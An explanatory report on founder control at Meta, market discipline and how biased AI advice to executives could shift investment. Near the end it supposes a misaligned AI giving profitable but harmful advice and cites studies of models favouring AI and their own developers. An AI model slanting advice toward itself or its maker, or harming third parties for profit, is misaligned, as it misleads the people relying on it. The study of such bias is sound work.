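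Loss limits are harder for companies to copy because a company can't return a rival it bought last year, whereas a fund can sell a share within seconds, though August 2007 showed that this can be expensive when many others are selling too. A company can divide some investments into stages and agree in advance on the results that would end the project, for example by testing a product in one region before building a factory, but this works only if somebody can enforce the agreement. A trading firm's risk manager can close a position over the trader's objections, but in most companies only the board can overrule a chief executive.

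## Who can overrule a founder who controls the votes?

A board can normally overrule a chief executive because it can dismiss them. That power is much weaker when the chief executive has enough votes to choose the directors. Some founders hold that many votes through dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than other owners. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes. Courts, lenders, regulators and staff still limit what he can do, but they have little power to reject a strategy just because it is unwise.

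### How 14% of the shares becomes 62% of the votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 14 with ten votes each, and other investors own 86 with one vote each. The founder has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, and wins by 140 to 86 even if every other investor votes against. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes each, controls this share of the votes:

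*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder has a majority with more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. Founders' shares usually lose their extra votes when sold, so a founder with 14 of 100 shares could sell four and still win by 100 votes to 90. Selling five would leave the founder with 90 votes against 91.

The company can also change the founder's share of the votes by issuing or buying back shares. If it issues 54 new one-vote shares to pay for a factory, the founder loses the majority. If it instead spends cash buying back ten shares from the other investors, the founder's share of the votes rises to 65% without the founder paying anything. Issuing shares with no votes would raise money without changing the founder's voting power.

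### How Meta's other shareholders voted

Zuckerberg's Class B shares in Meta carry ten votes each, and the Class A shares that most investors own carry one. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that his voting power rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026, partly because Meta bought back Class A shares. He can elect every director himself. Nasdaq's rules therefore don't require Meta to have a majority of independent directors, though it has chosen to, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026).

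Meta's other shareholders have repeatedly asked for one vote per share. In May 2026 their proposal lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Meta AGM Results*, by the governance blogger corpgov, recalculates the results without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming he followed the board's recommendations.

| Vote in May 2026 | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
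|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publishing results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Re-electing John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

Three proposals would have passed without Zuckerberg's votes, and Elkann would have fallen short of a majority. Equal voting also had outside support in 2024, which the sponsors of an earlier proposal put at 84%, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. But about 79% of outside investors' votes supported Zuckerberg's re-election, and outside investors joined him in rejecting the proposal on AI data. Many of them seem more interested in having the power to remove him than in using it.

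### What Zuckerberg's control lets Meta spend

Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, accounted for about $21 billion, or 18%, of the company's $117.7 billion in costs in 2025. It lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Meta (2026) expects the division to lose $18–19 billion this year and about $15 billion in 2027.

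Morningstar's analyst note *Meta Earnings* calls Reality Labs a "misallocation of capital" and says it has made investors doubt Meta's spending on AI, though the analyst considered the shares undervalued. If Meta had ordinary voting, investors might have forced it to cut the division years ago. The expected fall in the division's losses shows that a controlling founder can also change course without losing a vote. Meta says it is moving the money mainly to AI, so investors who wanted it back will not get it.

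The AI spending is much larger. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, more than half of its likely revenue for the year. In the third quarter, its capital expenditure exceeded what its operations brought in by $2.1 billion. Meta says AI is already raising its advertising revenue, and quarterly revenue grew by 26%. But it also says the newer AI investments will take longer to pay off, so nobody can yet tell whether the whole sum is well spent.

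Zuckerberg may be taking AI advice himself. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that he was building an AI agent to help him do his job, and that it retrieved answers he would otherwise have to get through layers of staff. The report is plausible but unconfirmed, because it relied on an unnamed source. It also described a tool for finding information, not one that sets strategy.

### Meta's plan for shares without votes

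In October 2026 Meta announced that every shareholder would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they owned. Meta could then sell more Class C shares to pay for AI, buy companies and reward staff without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. Entities through which he holds 56.1% of the votes had approved the plan a day earlier. According to Meta's *Information Statement* (2026), the law required no other shareholder's approval.

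A committee of independent directors negotiated with Mark Zuckerberg for months. It proposed that his extra votes end if he died, became disabled, left Meta or sold much of his stake, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). He refused, and said he would not support any large share sale that reduced his voting control. Gerut reports that the committee discussed resigning.

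The committee did win some limits. Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his Class C shares freely, but to sell any of the rest he would have to sell or convert an equal number of voting shares. Selling the free 20% would reduce his ownership from 13.4% to about 12.1% and leave his voting power at 60.6%. He told the directors that he might leave California because of a proposed wealth tax, and the new shares would help him pay it without giving up votes.

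Meta's need for money explains only part of the plan. Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg* reports that internal forecasts suggested Meta might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. But Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his majority. The arithmetic supports this, because he would keep his majority until Meta had issued roughly 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, nearly half its current total. The plan therefore mainly protected the size of his majority and his freedom to sell his own shares.

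Google, now part of Alphabet, did much the same for its founders. It announced a non-voting class in 2012, and shareholders sued. Under a settlement, Google promised to compensate holders of the new shares if these traded more than 1% below its one-vote shares in the first year, and in 2015 it owed them $522 million. The founders paid none of this and kept their votes. The settlement compensated shareholders for the lost vote but gave them no way to overrule the founders later.

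### Is founder control bad for a company's value?

In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that the danger grows faster and faster as a controller's stake shrinks. Suppose a project gives the controller a private benefit *B*, which could be money or just the pleasure of running it, and costs the company *L*. A controller who owns a fraction *s* of the company bears only *sL* of the loss, so the project is worthwhile for them whenever

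*L* < *B* / *s*

If the benefit is worth $100 million to the controller, a controller who owns half the company would accept a company loss of up to $200 million, of which other shareholders would bear up to $100 million. With a 13.4% stake, the controller would accept a loss of up to about $750 million. With a 5% stake, the limit rises to $2 billion, of which other shareholders would bear up to $1.9 billion.

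Research on real companies gives this argument some support. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 in *Extreme Governance* (2010). On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic interest. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic interest and less when they had more votes. The estimates were similar but less certain when the researchers tried to account for the possibility that weaker companies might choose dual-class shares in the first place. Zuckerberg's economic interest is far smaller than the average insider holding in the study, but his share of the votes is about the same.

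An earlier draft by the same researchers also linked voting control to lower investment. Critics of Meta usually complain that it invests too much, so findings about the average controlling shareholder in the 1990s may not apply to a technology founder today.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class companies when they first sold shares to the public, but that this premium typically disappeared within about six to nine years. One likely reason is that a founder's vision is most valuable at the start, while founders tend to sell shares over time and keep their votes. These findings support ending the extra votes after a fixed period. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American investors, recommends seven years, and Meta has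 been listed for 14.

Meta's board replies that the structure lets managers concentrate on the long term. This is a serious argument. If the hospital-equipment maker needed ten years to develop a new scanner, investors who saw only the early losses might replace its managers in year three, but a founder with a majority could protect the project. Meta also points out that its share price has risen by more than 1,700% since it went public, compared with about 495% for the S&P 500. One company's success is not enough to show that founder control works in general, but it explains why many investors still support Zuckerberg as a director.

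Another defence is that nobody had to buy the shares. Zuckerberg's extra votes were public when Meta sold shares in 2012, so investors could demand a lower price or stay away. That is mostly fair for someone who picks individual shares, but less convincing for people whose pension follows an index, because their fund holds Meta whether or not they like its voting rules. The Class C plan weakens the argument further, since it would let Zuckerberg change the terms after investors had bought.

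The research on selfish controllers covers only part of the danger from bad AI advice. Zuckerberg would bear about $1.3 billion of a $10 billion mistake, so he has a strong reason to avoid one. But a founder with a large stake can still believe a model's wrong forecast and lose money along with the other shareholders.

### What still limits a controller

Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder owes the company and its other shareholders a duty of loyalty, and must not use that control to benefit at their expense. Mint reports that Meta abandoned an earlier plan for non-voting shares in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify about it in court. Directors must also monitor whether the company obeys the law. In 2025, Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of claims that they had neglected this duty over users' privacy.

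Union pension funds and other shareholders are also challenging the new plan in court, through a proposed class action brought in October (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Mint names the California State Teachers' Retirement System among the investors behind the challenge. They say Zuckerberg put undue pressure on the board. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares before or during the trial, due to start on 19 April 2027. The agreement also delays a planned $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* (2026).

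An independent committee can refuse a particular deal, as Meta's could have done. But it can't make a controller accept a proposal, and the controller can replace its members at the next election. Its members' strongest option may be to resign publicly, which would embarrass the controller and help anyone who sued.

Lenders have influence over a company that needs their money, and Meta now needs outside money. It has noted that borrowing on this scale could damage its credit rating. Selling non-voting shares would reduce its dependence on lenders, but investors could refuse to buy them or insist on a low price.

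Regulators can make some decisions expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $18.6 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. That is nearly what Reality Labs loses in a year. But regulators act on harm to users or competitors, and have no say in whether headsets are a good investment.

Staff can leave or refuse to carry out a plan. Meta recorded $21 billion of share-based pay in the first nine months of 2026, so a strategy that lowers the share price also cuts employees' pay. This gives skilled engineers some power over a founder who wants to keep them, though less when the company is shrinking, as Meta did when its workforce fell by 15% in a year.

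### How Delaware's 2025 amendments changed the rules

Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025, after some companies had moved their legal home to other states or threatened to. Until then, a controller who got a benefit from a deal that other shareholders did not get usually faced a strict test called entire fairness, which required the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. In a 2024 case about Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller could avoid this test only with the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders' votes.

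Since the amendments, either approval is enough for most deals. A controller needs both only when buying out the other shareholders to take the company private. Courts also presume that directors who meet stock-exchange independence rules are independent for this purpose, unless a shareholder can point to substantial and specific facts to the contrary. Controllers no longer pay damages for breaching the duty of care.

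Meta used a committee and did not put the plan to its other shareholders, who might well have rejected it. Under the old rules, that would have left the plan open to the entire fairness test. Now much depends on whether the committee was independent. Tony Xu of DoorDash, one of the directors who negotiated the plan, disclosed that he is Zuckerberg's friend but said the friendship would not impair his judgement.

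Courts can still block such plans despite the amendments. A Delaware court blocked a share restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of the internet company Cloudflare, but let the company seek an immediate review, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

The amendments also restrict which company records shareholders can inspect before they sue, a less noticed change that matters more for AI advice. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing are limited mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, with narrow exceptions. They could rarely get a founder's private chats with a model this way. The sellers in the Krafton case could get the surviving messages because they already had a contract claim, but Meta's shareholders would usually have to build a case without such messages.

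Even the old rules would have done little about a strategy that was simply wrong. If a founder followed a model's advice to spend $140 billion on data centres and received no special benefit, the founder would normally have no conflict of interest, so the business judgment rule would apply.

### Advising someone whom nobody can outvote

At a company without a controlling shareholder, bad advice may have to get past several people. Suppose a model's bias makes a poor acquisition look attractive, and the chief executive, the board and the large shareholders each have a 40% chance of noticing the problem, independently. If any one of them could stop the deal, it would go ahead about 22% of the time (0.6³). If only the chief executive could stop it, it would go ahead 60% of the time, even though the others were just as likely to notice the problem.

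The same arithmetic works against good ideas. If each group had a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual but excellent plan, three groups with a veto would also approve it only 22% of the time. This is the best reason to let a founder decide alone, which may also keep companies from all following the same conventional advice. The calculation overstates how well vetoes protect ordinary companies from bad plans, because shareholders don't vote on most investments. Directors who consult the same model as the chief executive are also less likely to notice its mistakes.

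Many founders with a majority of the votes probably still listen to objections, but people have less reason to object when they know they can't outvote the founder, and the founder can choose whom to ask. Maria Park could warn Krafton's chief executive because he consulted her as well as ChatGPT. An agent that lets a chief executive skip layers of staff will save time, but some of those staff might have noticed a false assumption in the question. Directors of a controlled company could ask to see the founder's prompts and the answers before they approve a large investment. If the founder refused, they would have to decide whether to resign over it.

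## Would markets, shareholders and auditors correct a strategy steered by AI?

When nobody inside a company rejects bad advice, people outside it may still make the mistake expensive. Market discipline is the pressure that competitors, investors, lenders and acquirers put on a company that makes bad decisions. Auditors, regulators and journalists add to it. These outsiders together would probably correct an AI-advised strategy that left one company visibly behind its rivals, though often only after several years. They are much less likely to correct a mistake shared by a whole industry, and markets may even reward advice that makes money by harming other people.

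### Competitors, share prices and lenders

Customers judge a company's products and prices. If a hospital-equipment maker follows a model's advice and develops a scanner that hospitals don't want, its rivals will take its sales. That could take months for cheap supplies but years for machines that hospitals rarely replace. Customers can't tell whether the company overpaid for a rival, because its products stay the same. A rich company can also absorb losses for a long time, as Meta has done with Reality Labs.

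Share prices react to news within seconds, but most investors know only what the company has published. In the hospital-equipment example, an optimistic growth forecast justified paying $167 million for a rival instead of $143 million. If the acquiring company is worth $2 billion, the extra $24 million is 1.2% of its value, and a share price can easily move that much on an ordinary day. Even a clear fall in the price won't change the strategy until directors, shareholders or someone looking to buy the company act on it.

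Lenders often see more than shareholders do, because many loan contracts require regular financial reports. Many also limit how much the company can borrow, and if it breaks a limit, lenders can quickly demand repayment or refuse new loans. But lenders mainly want their money back, so they have little reason to object if a company wastes half its profits and can still pay the interest.

### Takeovers, activists and short sellers

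Another company can buy a badly run one, replace its managers and reverse its strategy. This usually takes months, and it pays only when the mistake is large. Suppose the company would be worth *V* if it were well run, and a bad strategy has reduced that by a fraction *m*. A buyer who has to pay 30% more than the current value, and who can fully repair the damage, makes money only if

1.3 × (1 − *m*) × *V* < *V*

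so *m* has to be more than about 23%. A strategy that has cost the company a tenth of its value won't attract this buyer. Nor will a takeover recover money that the company has already overpaid for an acquisition.

Activist investors need far less money than takeover bidders because they buy only a small stake in a company. They compare its returns, costs and debts with those of similar companies, then campaign for changes, often for months. They rarely see how managers reached a decision.

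Short sellers, who bet that the share price will fall, can be faster because they can publish their criticism as soon as they have taken a position. But they pay to borrow the shares and lose money while the price rises, so they look for problems that other investors will soon recognise rather than a strategy that will probably fail in six years.

### How often poor performance costs chief executives their jobs

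Much of this pressure works through the board's power to replace the chief executive. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) studied 2,727 departures of chief executives from listed American companies between 1993 and 2011. Companies often present a dismissal as a retirement, so the researchers did not try to tell the two apart. Their simpler method assumed that departures from the best-performing tenth of companies had nothing to do with performance, and attributed any higher departure rate elsewhere to poor performance.

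About 7.7% of chief executives left each year in the best-performing tenth and 18.7% in the worst. The yearly chance that poor performance alone would end a chief executive's time in the worst tenth was therefore about

(18.7% − 7.7%) / (100% − 7.7%) ≈ 12%

The division allows for people who would have left anyway. Across all the companies, poor performance caused 38% to 55% of departures, depending on the method, which is about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced.

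Boards therefore respond to failure more than those studies suggested, but slowly. They reacted mainly to performance over the previous three or four years. A chief executive in the worst-performing tenth still had an 81% chance of keeping the job for another year, and at that rate would have about a 54% chance of keeping it for three.

In a summary of the study, Jenter and Lewellen explain that CEO departures linked to performance became more common around scandals, activist campaigns and sales by large investors. Boards also replaced founders who performed badly, though a founder who controls the votes is harder to remove.

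Replacing a chief executive doesn't necessarily change the advice a company gets. A board that dismisses its chief executive over a failed acquisition may never learn that a chatbot suggested the growth rate assumed in the deal, and the successor may well consult the same model.

### Who finds out what managers hide

Research on fraud shows who tends to discover what managers would rather hide. It can't show how often outsiders would discover that managers had followed bad advice, because doing so is usually legal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004.

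| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lenders and bondholders | 0% |

Others, including law firms and short sellers, account for the rest. Share prices fell about 20% on average in the two days around the revelations, so most investors evidently had not known.

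The sample includes only frauds that somebody caught. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. Economists used the extra misconduct that surfaced to estimate that normally no more than about a third of misconduct comes to light.

Employees exposed the most cases because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. AI advice could weaken this source, because a chief executive who develops a strategy in a private chat rather than with a team may leave no employees who know how it came about. Reporting can also damage an employee's career. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can more often claim a share of the money the government recovers,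 and 14% elsewhere. Such rewards wouldn't encourage employees to report a chief executive who honestly follows bad advice, because that isn't fraud.

Auditors check whether the accounts are fair. They don't judge the strategy, but they do examine some of the forecasts behind it. A company that has bought a rival normally records goodwill, the part of the price that exceeds the value of the rival's identifiable assets. Common accounting rules require the company to test regularly whether that figure is still justified. The hospital-equipment maker's auditor might question a 3% growth forecast during this test, but only after the company had paid for the rival. Strong profits elsewhere in the same division could also hide a loss on the purchase.

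Rules can change how much auditors find. Dyck and colleagues report that auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after new standards in 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. American policy may now be moving the other way. Ahmadi reports in *2026 Proxy Season* that in May 2026 the SEC proposed ending the requirement that many mid-sized companies have an auditor vouch for their internal financial controls.

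Regulators can demand private documents, so they can see far more than most outsiders. But they usually need to suspect a breach of the law before they investigate, and they can take years. McKinsey agreed to its first large opioid settlement eight years after it advised Purdue to "turbocharge" sales.

Journalists can publish within hours of receiving a leak, though an investigation may take months. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the frauds by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose from 13% to 24%, which suggests that reporters concentrate on the biggest scandals. A mediocre strategy at a medium-sized company will probably not interest them.

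### When the whole industry makes the same mistake

Investors and boards often judge a company by comparing it with its competitors. If 20 equipment makers follow the same overoptimistic forecast and each loses a fifth of its value, each has matched the industry average. An activist investor who compares them will find nothing unusual, and customers will have no better-advised company to switch to.

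Executives don't entirely escape the consequences. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 1,590 departures between 1993 and 2001 and found that boards also dismissed chief executives when the whole industry did badly. A fall in industry performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th made a forced departure about 50% more likely. If 3% of chief executives were normally forced out each year, the figure would rise to 4.5%.

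This gives executives some reason to fear a shared error, but only a weak reason to look for one. Dismissals rise after bad years whatever the cause, including recessions that no chief executive could have prevented. An executive who rejects the common forecast also risks looking foolish for several years before the others turn out to be wrong.

### Advice that makes money by harming others

Markets punish decisions that lose money, but a model's bias can be profitable. If a model favours medical equipment that works only with the manufacturer's own expensive supplies, hospitals and patients pay more, while the manufacturer's profits and share price rise. Lenders become more willing to lend, activist shareholders have nothing to complain about, and competitors may copy the idea.

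McKinsey's plan for Purdue shows how long such a strategy can last before public authorities impose penalties. Competition can still help if a rival attracts hospitals by selling equipment that accepts any supplier's products. Otherwise, correction depends on regulators, courts, journalists and employees. Investors would offer little resistance to a misaligned AI whose advice made them money, even if that advice did serious harm elsewhere.

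### When investors use the same model

Analysts and fund managers can ask a model whether an acquisition makes sense, just as the chief executive did. Suppose five analysts each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in the deal. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five accept the answer of one model with the same 30% chance, it falls to 30%. If three use the model and two do their own analysis, it is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). A few independent analysts can therefore make a flaw much more likely to be noticed, but this protects other investors only if they listen.

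Shareholder voting has had a similar problem for years. Large fund managers own shares in thousands of companies, and many rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the American market. In January 2026 the head of the SEC's investment management division, speaking in a personal capacity, said that many fund managers use an adviser's recommendations as their default votes and that overriding a default takes effort (SEC's *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*).

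### JPMorgan replaces its proxy advisers

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business cut ties with proxy advisers and adopted an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ for votes at American companies. The platform manages votes and analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. The bank had previously said it was removing the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems, and this step also replaced the services that helped it cast votes.

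Accounts differ on how much the AI decides. Torrenzano's *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026) says JPMorgan will rely solely on the platform, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026) describes an in-house team that makes the decisions with the help of AI tools. The difference matters less if the team rarely overrides the AI. Torrenzano says the business manages more than $7 trillion for clients, while *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives about $4 trillion. Either sum makes the business an important voter at many companies.

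Wells Fargo announced an internal voting system on 28 January, according to Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026). The system uses technology from Broadridge, which handles much of the paperwork of shareholder voting. Politics also contributed to the wider retreat from proxy advisers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review them, partly because of their positions on diversity and the environment.

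Torrenzano argues that JPMorgan may have become a new gatekeeper in place of the ones it criticised. In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, company director Sadowsky (2026) worries more about mistakes that nobody can trace. She imagines a system that confuses a board's chair with a namesake involved in a scandal. The company would see only the lost votes and might have no analyst to call. This hypothetical case shows why a fund manager that uses AI should tell companies how to correct a factual error before the vote.

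So far, shareholder votes seem to have become less uniform. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes how the voting blocs that used to make results easy to predict are breaking up. Ahmadi also reports a less predictable season and gives several reasons besides AI. Glass Lewis is moving away from its standard voting policy, the largest fund managers have split up their voting teams, and some let clients choose how to vote. Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*), although this may simply be because shareholders submitted fewer weak ones.

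AI could continue this trend. Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026) predicts that AI will help fund managers replace the proxy advisers' standard policies with their own. But two managers with different policies could still use the same underlying model, which could misread a company's filing in the same way for both. One season of varied votes, when much else was also changing, doesn't rule out such shared errors.

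Shareholder voting is an indirect check on strategy, and Ahmadi reports that fund managers have been stressing that strategy belongs to management and the board.

### Does AI make scrutiny cheaper?

AI also makes it cheaper to check what companies publish. Suppose a small investor owns $10,000 of shares and a bad acquisition would reduce their value by 2%. Paying an analyst $1,000 to avoid a $200 loss makes no sense, but spending a few dollars on a chatbot might. In an afternoon, a reporter could use a chatbot to compare ten years of a company's promises with its results.

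In the fraud study, Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made people 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud, but the effect disappeared once they gave more weight to the largest cases. They concluded that the cost of gathering information is an important barrier only in smaller cases. This suggests that cheap analysis should help most at companies that analysts and journalists now neglect, though even a very good model won't reveal a chief executive's private chats.

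Small investors also have to act on what they learn. ExxonMobil says that individual investors left about 75% of their shares unvoted in 2025. In response, the company lets them give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, which they can cancel or override. The SEC official who criticised default votes imagines AI agents that read hundreds of companies' voting documents, compare them with a fund manager's stated values and recommend votes at almost no cost. He says people would need to review the results. If individuals could use such agents too, they might vote against boards more often, whereas Exxon's programme mostly adds votes for the board.

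Jørgensen, who works for the board-software company Board Intelligence, argues that directors will find it harder to excuse missing a risk that widely available tools could have found. That would give directors a reason to look for errors, but they might still rely on the chief executive's model to find them.

Competitors and investors can also profit from other people's errors without correcting them. If 19 equipment makers build too many factories, the twentieth can wait and buy one cheaply, but the others still lose money. Goldman Sachs's insurance against AIG's failure helped protect Goldman, but it didn't stop AIG from selling its swaps. Someone who spots a common error may even prefer to stay quiet until they have finished betting against it.

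### What companies have to disclose

Investors could judge AI-advised decisions better if they knew about the advice. American listed companies must disclose their main risks and describe the board's role in overseeing risk. These rules can cover AI when it matters enough to investors, for example if a company's main product depends on one supplier's model. A chief executive's conversation with a chatbot about strategy would rarely matter enough on its own to require disclosure.

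Shareholders who vote on a merger usually learn more. The company describes how the deal came about and summarises the bank's fairness opinion and the forecasts behind it. Shareholders may see the growth rate without learning that an AI model suggested it. American funds must also report every year how they voted, but the reports don't show whether a person or an AI system chose the vote.

In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies explain what they mean by AI, how their boards oversee it and, where it is material, how they use it. But the SEC's May 2026 proposal would allow less disclosure in general. About 81% of reporting companies would qualify for some form of reduced disclosure, up from 52% now, Ahmadi reports.

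Regulators have acted against companies that exaggerate how they use AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about a product that took drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, when people were still involved in most orders.

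A company could also mislead investors in the opposite direction, by crediting its board with independent analysis that came largely from a chatbot. Securities law can cover that too if the statement is false and important to investors, but the deception would be harder to catch. Former staff at Presto could see people taking the orders, whereas the only record of a director's reliance on a chatbot may be in a personal account. Merger documents would be a practical place to start disclosing such reliance, because companies already publish their forecasts there and could say whether a model produced them and who checked them.

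## How could AI advice to a few executives influence the whole economy?

Market discipline works better on one badly advised company than on many companies that make the same mistake. AI advice could therefore influence the wider economy even if people still approved every decision. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. A few people direct a large share of investment.
2. These people take facts, options and drafts from a few AI models.
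3. The models' advice has a systematic lean.
4. Neither the executives nor the people who review their decisions correct the lean.

The amount of money that a lean moves is roughly

*I* × *q* × *c* × (1 − *k*)

where *I* is total investment, *q* is the share of it that a model helped to plan, *c* is the share of that money that the lean would send somewhere else, and *k* is the chance that somebody corrects the mistake. If *I* is $730 billion, *q* is 50%, *c* is 10% and *k* is 80%, the lean moves $7.3 billion, or 1% of the total. Companies publish *I*, but nobody has measured the other three, so the real effect could be far larger or close to zero. If different models lean in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel.

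### A few people direct a large share of investment

Four technology companies provide the clearest evidence for this premise. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure they forecast for 2026, most of which is for chips and data centres.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
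| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October total. The four chief executives and their boards, perhaps 50 people, make the final decisions on this spending, and one founder controls the votes at Meta. A 1% change in their plans would move $7.2–7.4 billion. SpaceX may soon belong in this group, since it plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

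Companies, households and governments worldwide invest very roughly $30 trillion a year, so the four companies' spending is only 2–3% of the total. They have more influence in particular markets, such as those for chips and electricity.

The 50 people also can't spend the money however they like. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. Such changes would make the effect of a small bias in AI advice very hard to notice. Amazon's plan alone rose by $20 billion between January and July, nearly three times as much as a 1% shift in the four companies' total.

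### These people take facts, options and drafts from a few models

More than half of respondents to OnBoard's survey used ChatGPT for board work, and 59% of executives in the Capgemini Research Institute's survey used AI at least selectively in strategic decisions. An executive who never uses a chatbot can still depend on one if an analyst used it to draw up the options.

But these surveys count users, and someone who asks a model to tidy up a paragraph depends on it much less than someone who asks which company to buy. It is also unclear how the leaders of the four biggest spenders use AI for these decisions. All four companies build their own language models, so their executives may well use different ones, and the companies employ thousands of specialists who can check an answer.

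Smaller companies have fewer specialists and probably rely more on public chatbots, but each invests far less. The companies that invest the most may therefore be among the least dependent on a model's advice. This weakens the argument that advice to a few executives could influence the whole economy, but it is less of a problem for the broader argument that thousands of ordinary companies could do so by following similar advice.

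### The models' advice has a systematic lean

The "trendslop" experiments found that models from several developers recommend the same fashionable strategies. Models also seem biased toward AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models 100 questions about the best investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. The questions did not mention AI, but 75% of the models' top-five lists included it, usually in first place. It appeared on nearly every list of startup ideas and on 41% of the investment lists.

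This doesn't prove bias, because AI may be a good answer to many of these questions. The questions also asked what was best or most promising "right now", and other researchers have found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The salary test in the same study is stronger evidence. The researchers matched AI jobs in American government records with similar jobs outside AI, then swapped only the titles. The AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2% on average, while the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. In another test, models overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications that AI courses award by about 28% more than for other computing courses.

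The models' estimate of the AI premium was about 7.3% too high (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073). Suppose a model overvalued AI projects by the same percentage, and a hospital-equipment maker is choosing between AI software worth $100 million and a new scanner worth $105 million. The model would value the software at about $107 million and recommend it, which would cost the company $5 million. If the scanner were worth $110 million, the model would still recommend the scanner. An overestimate of this size therefore affects only close decisions, though companies may face many of those.

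Nobody has shown that models overrate projects the way they overestimate salaries. The researchers also tested the models without web access and turned off or minimised their step-by-step reasoning where they could. An executive's AI tool, by contrast, might look up the real figures.

### Do models favour the companies that made them?

A model that favours its own developer could influence which AI supplier a company chooses. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They asked each model to discuss the stories, for example by saying how a story reflected on the company, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. They estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about their own developer, after allowing for differences between models and stories.

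| Developer | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba | 0.00 |
| Meta | 0.00 |
| Google | −0.01 |

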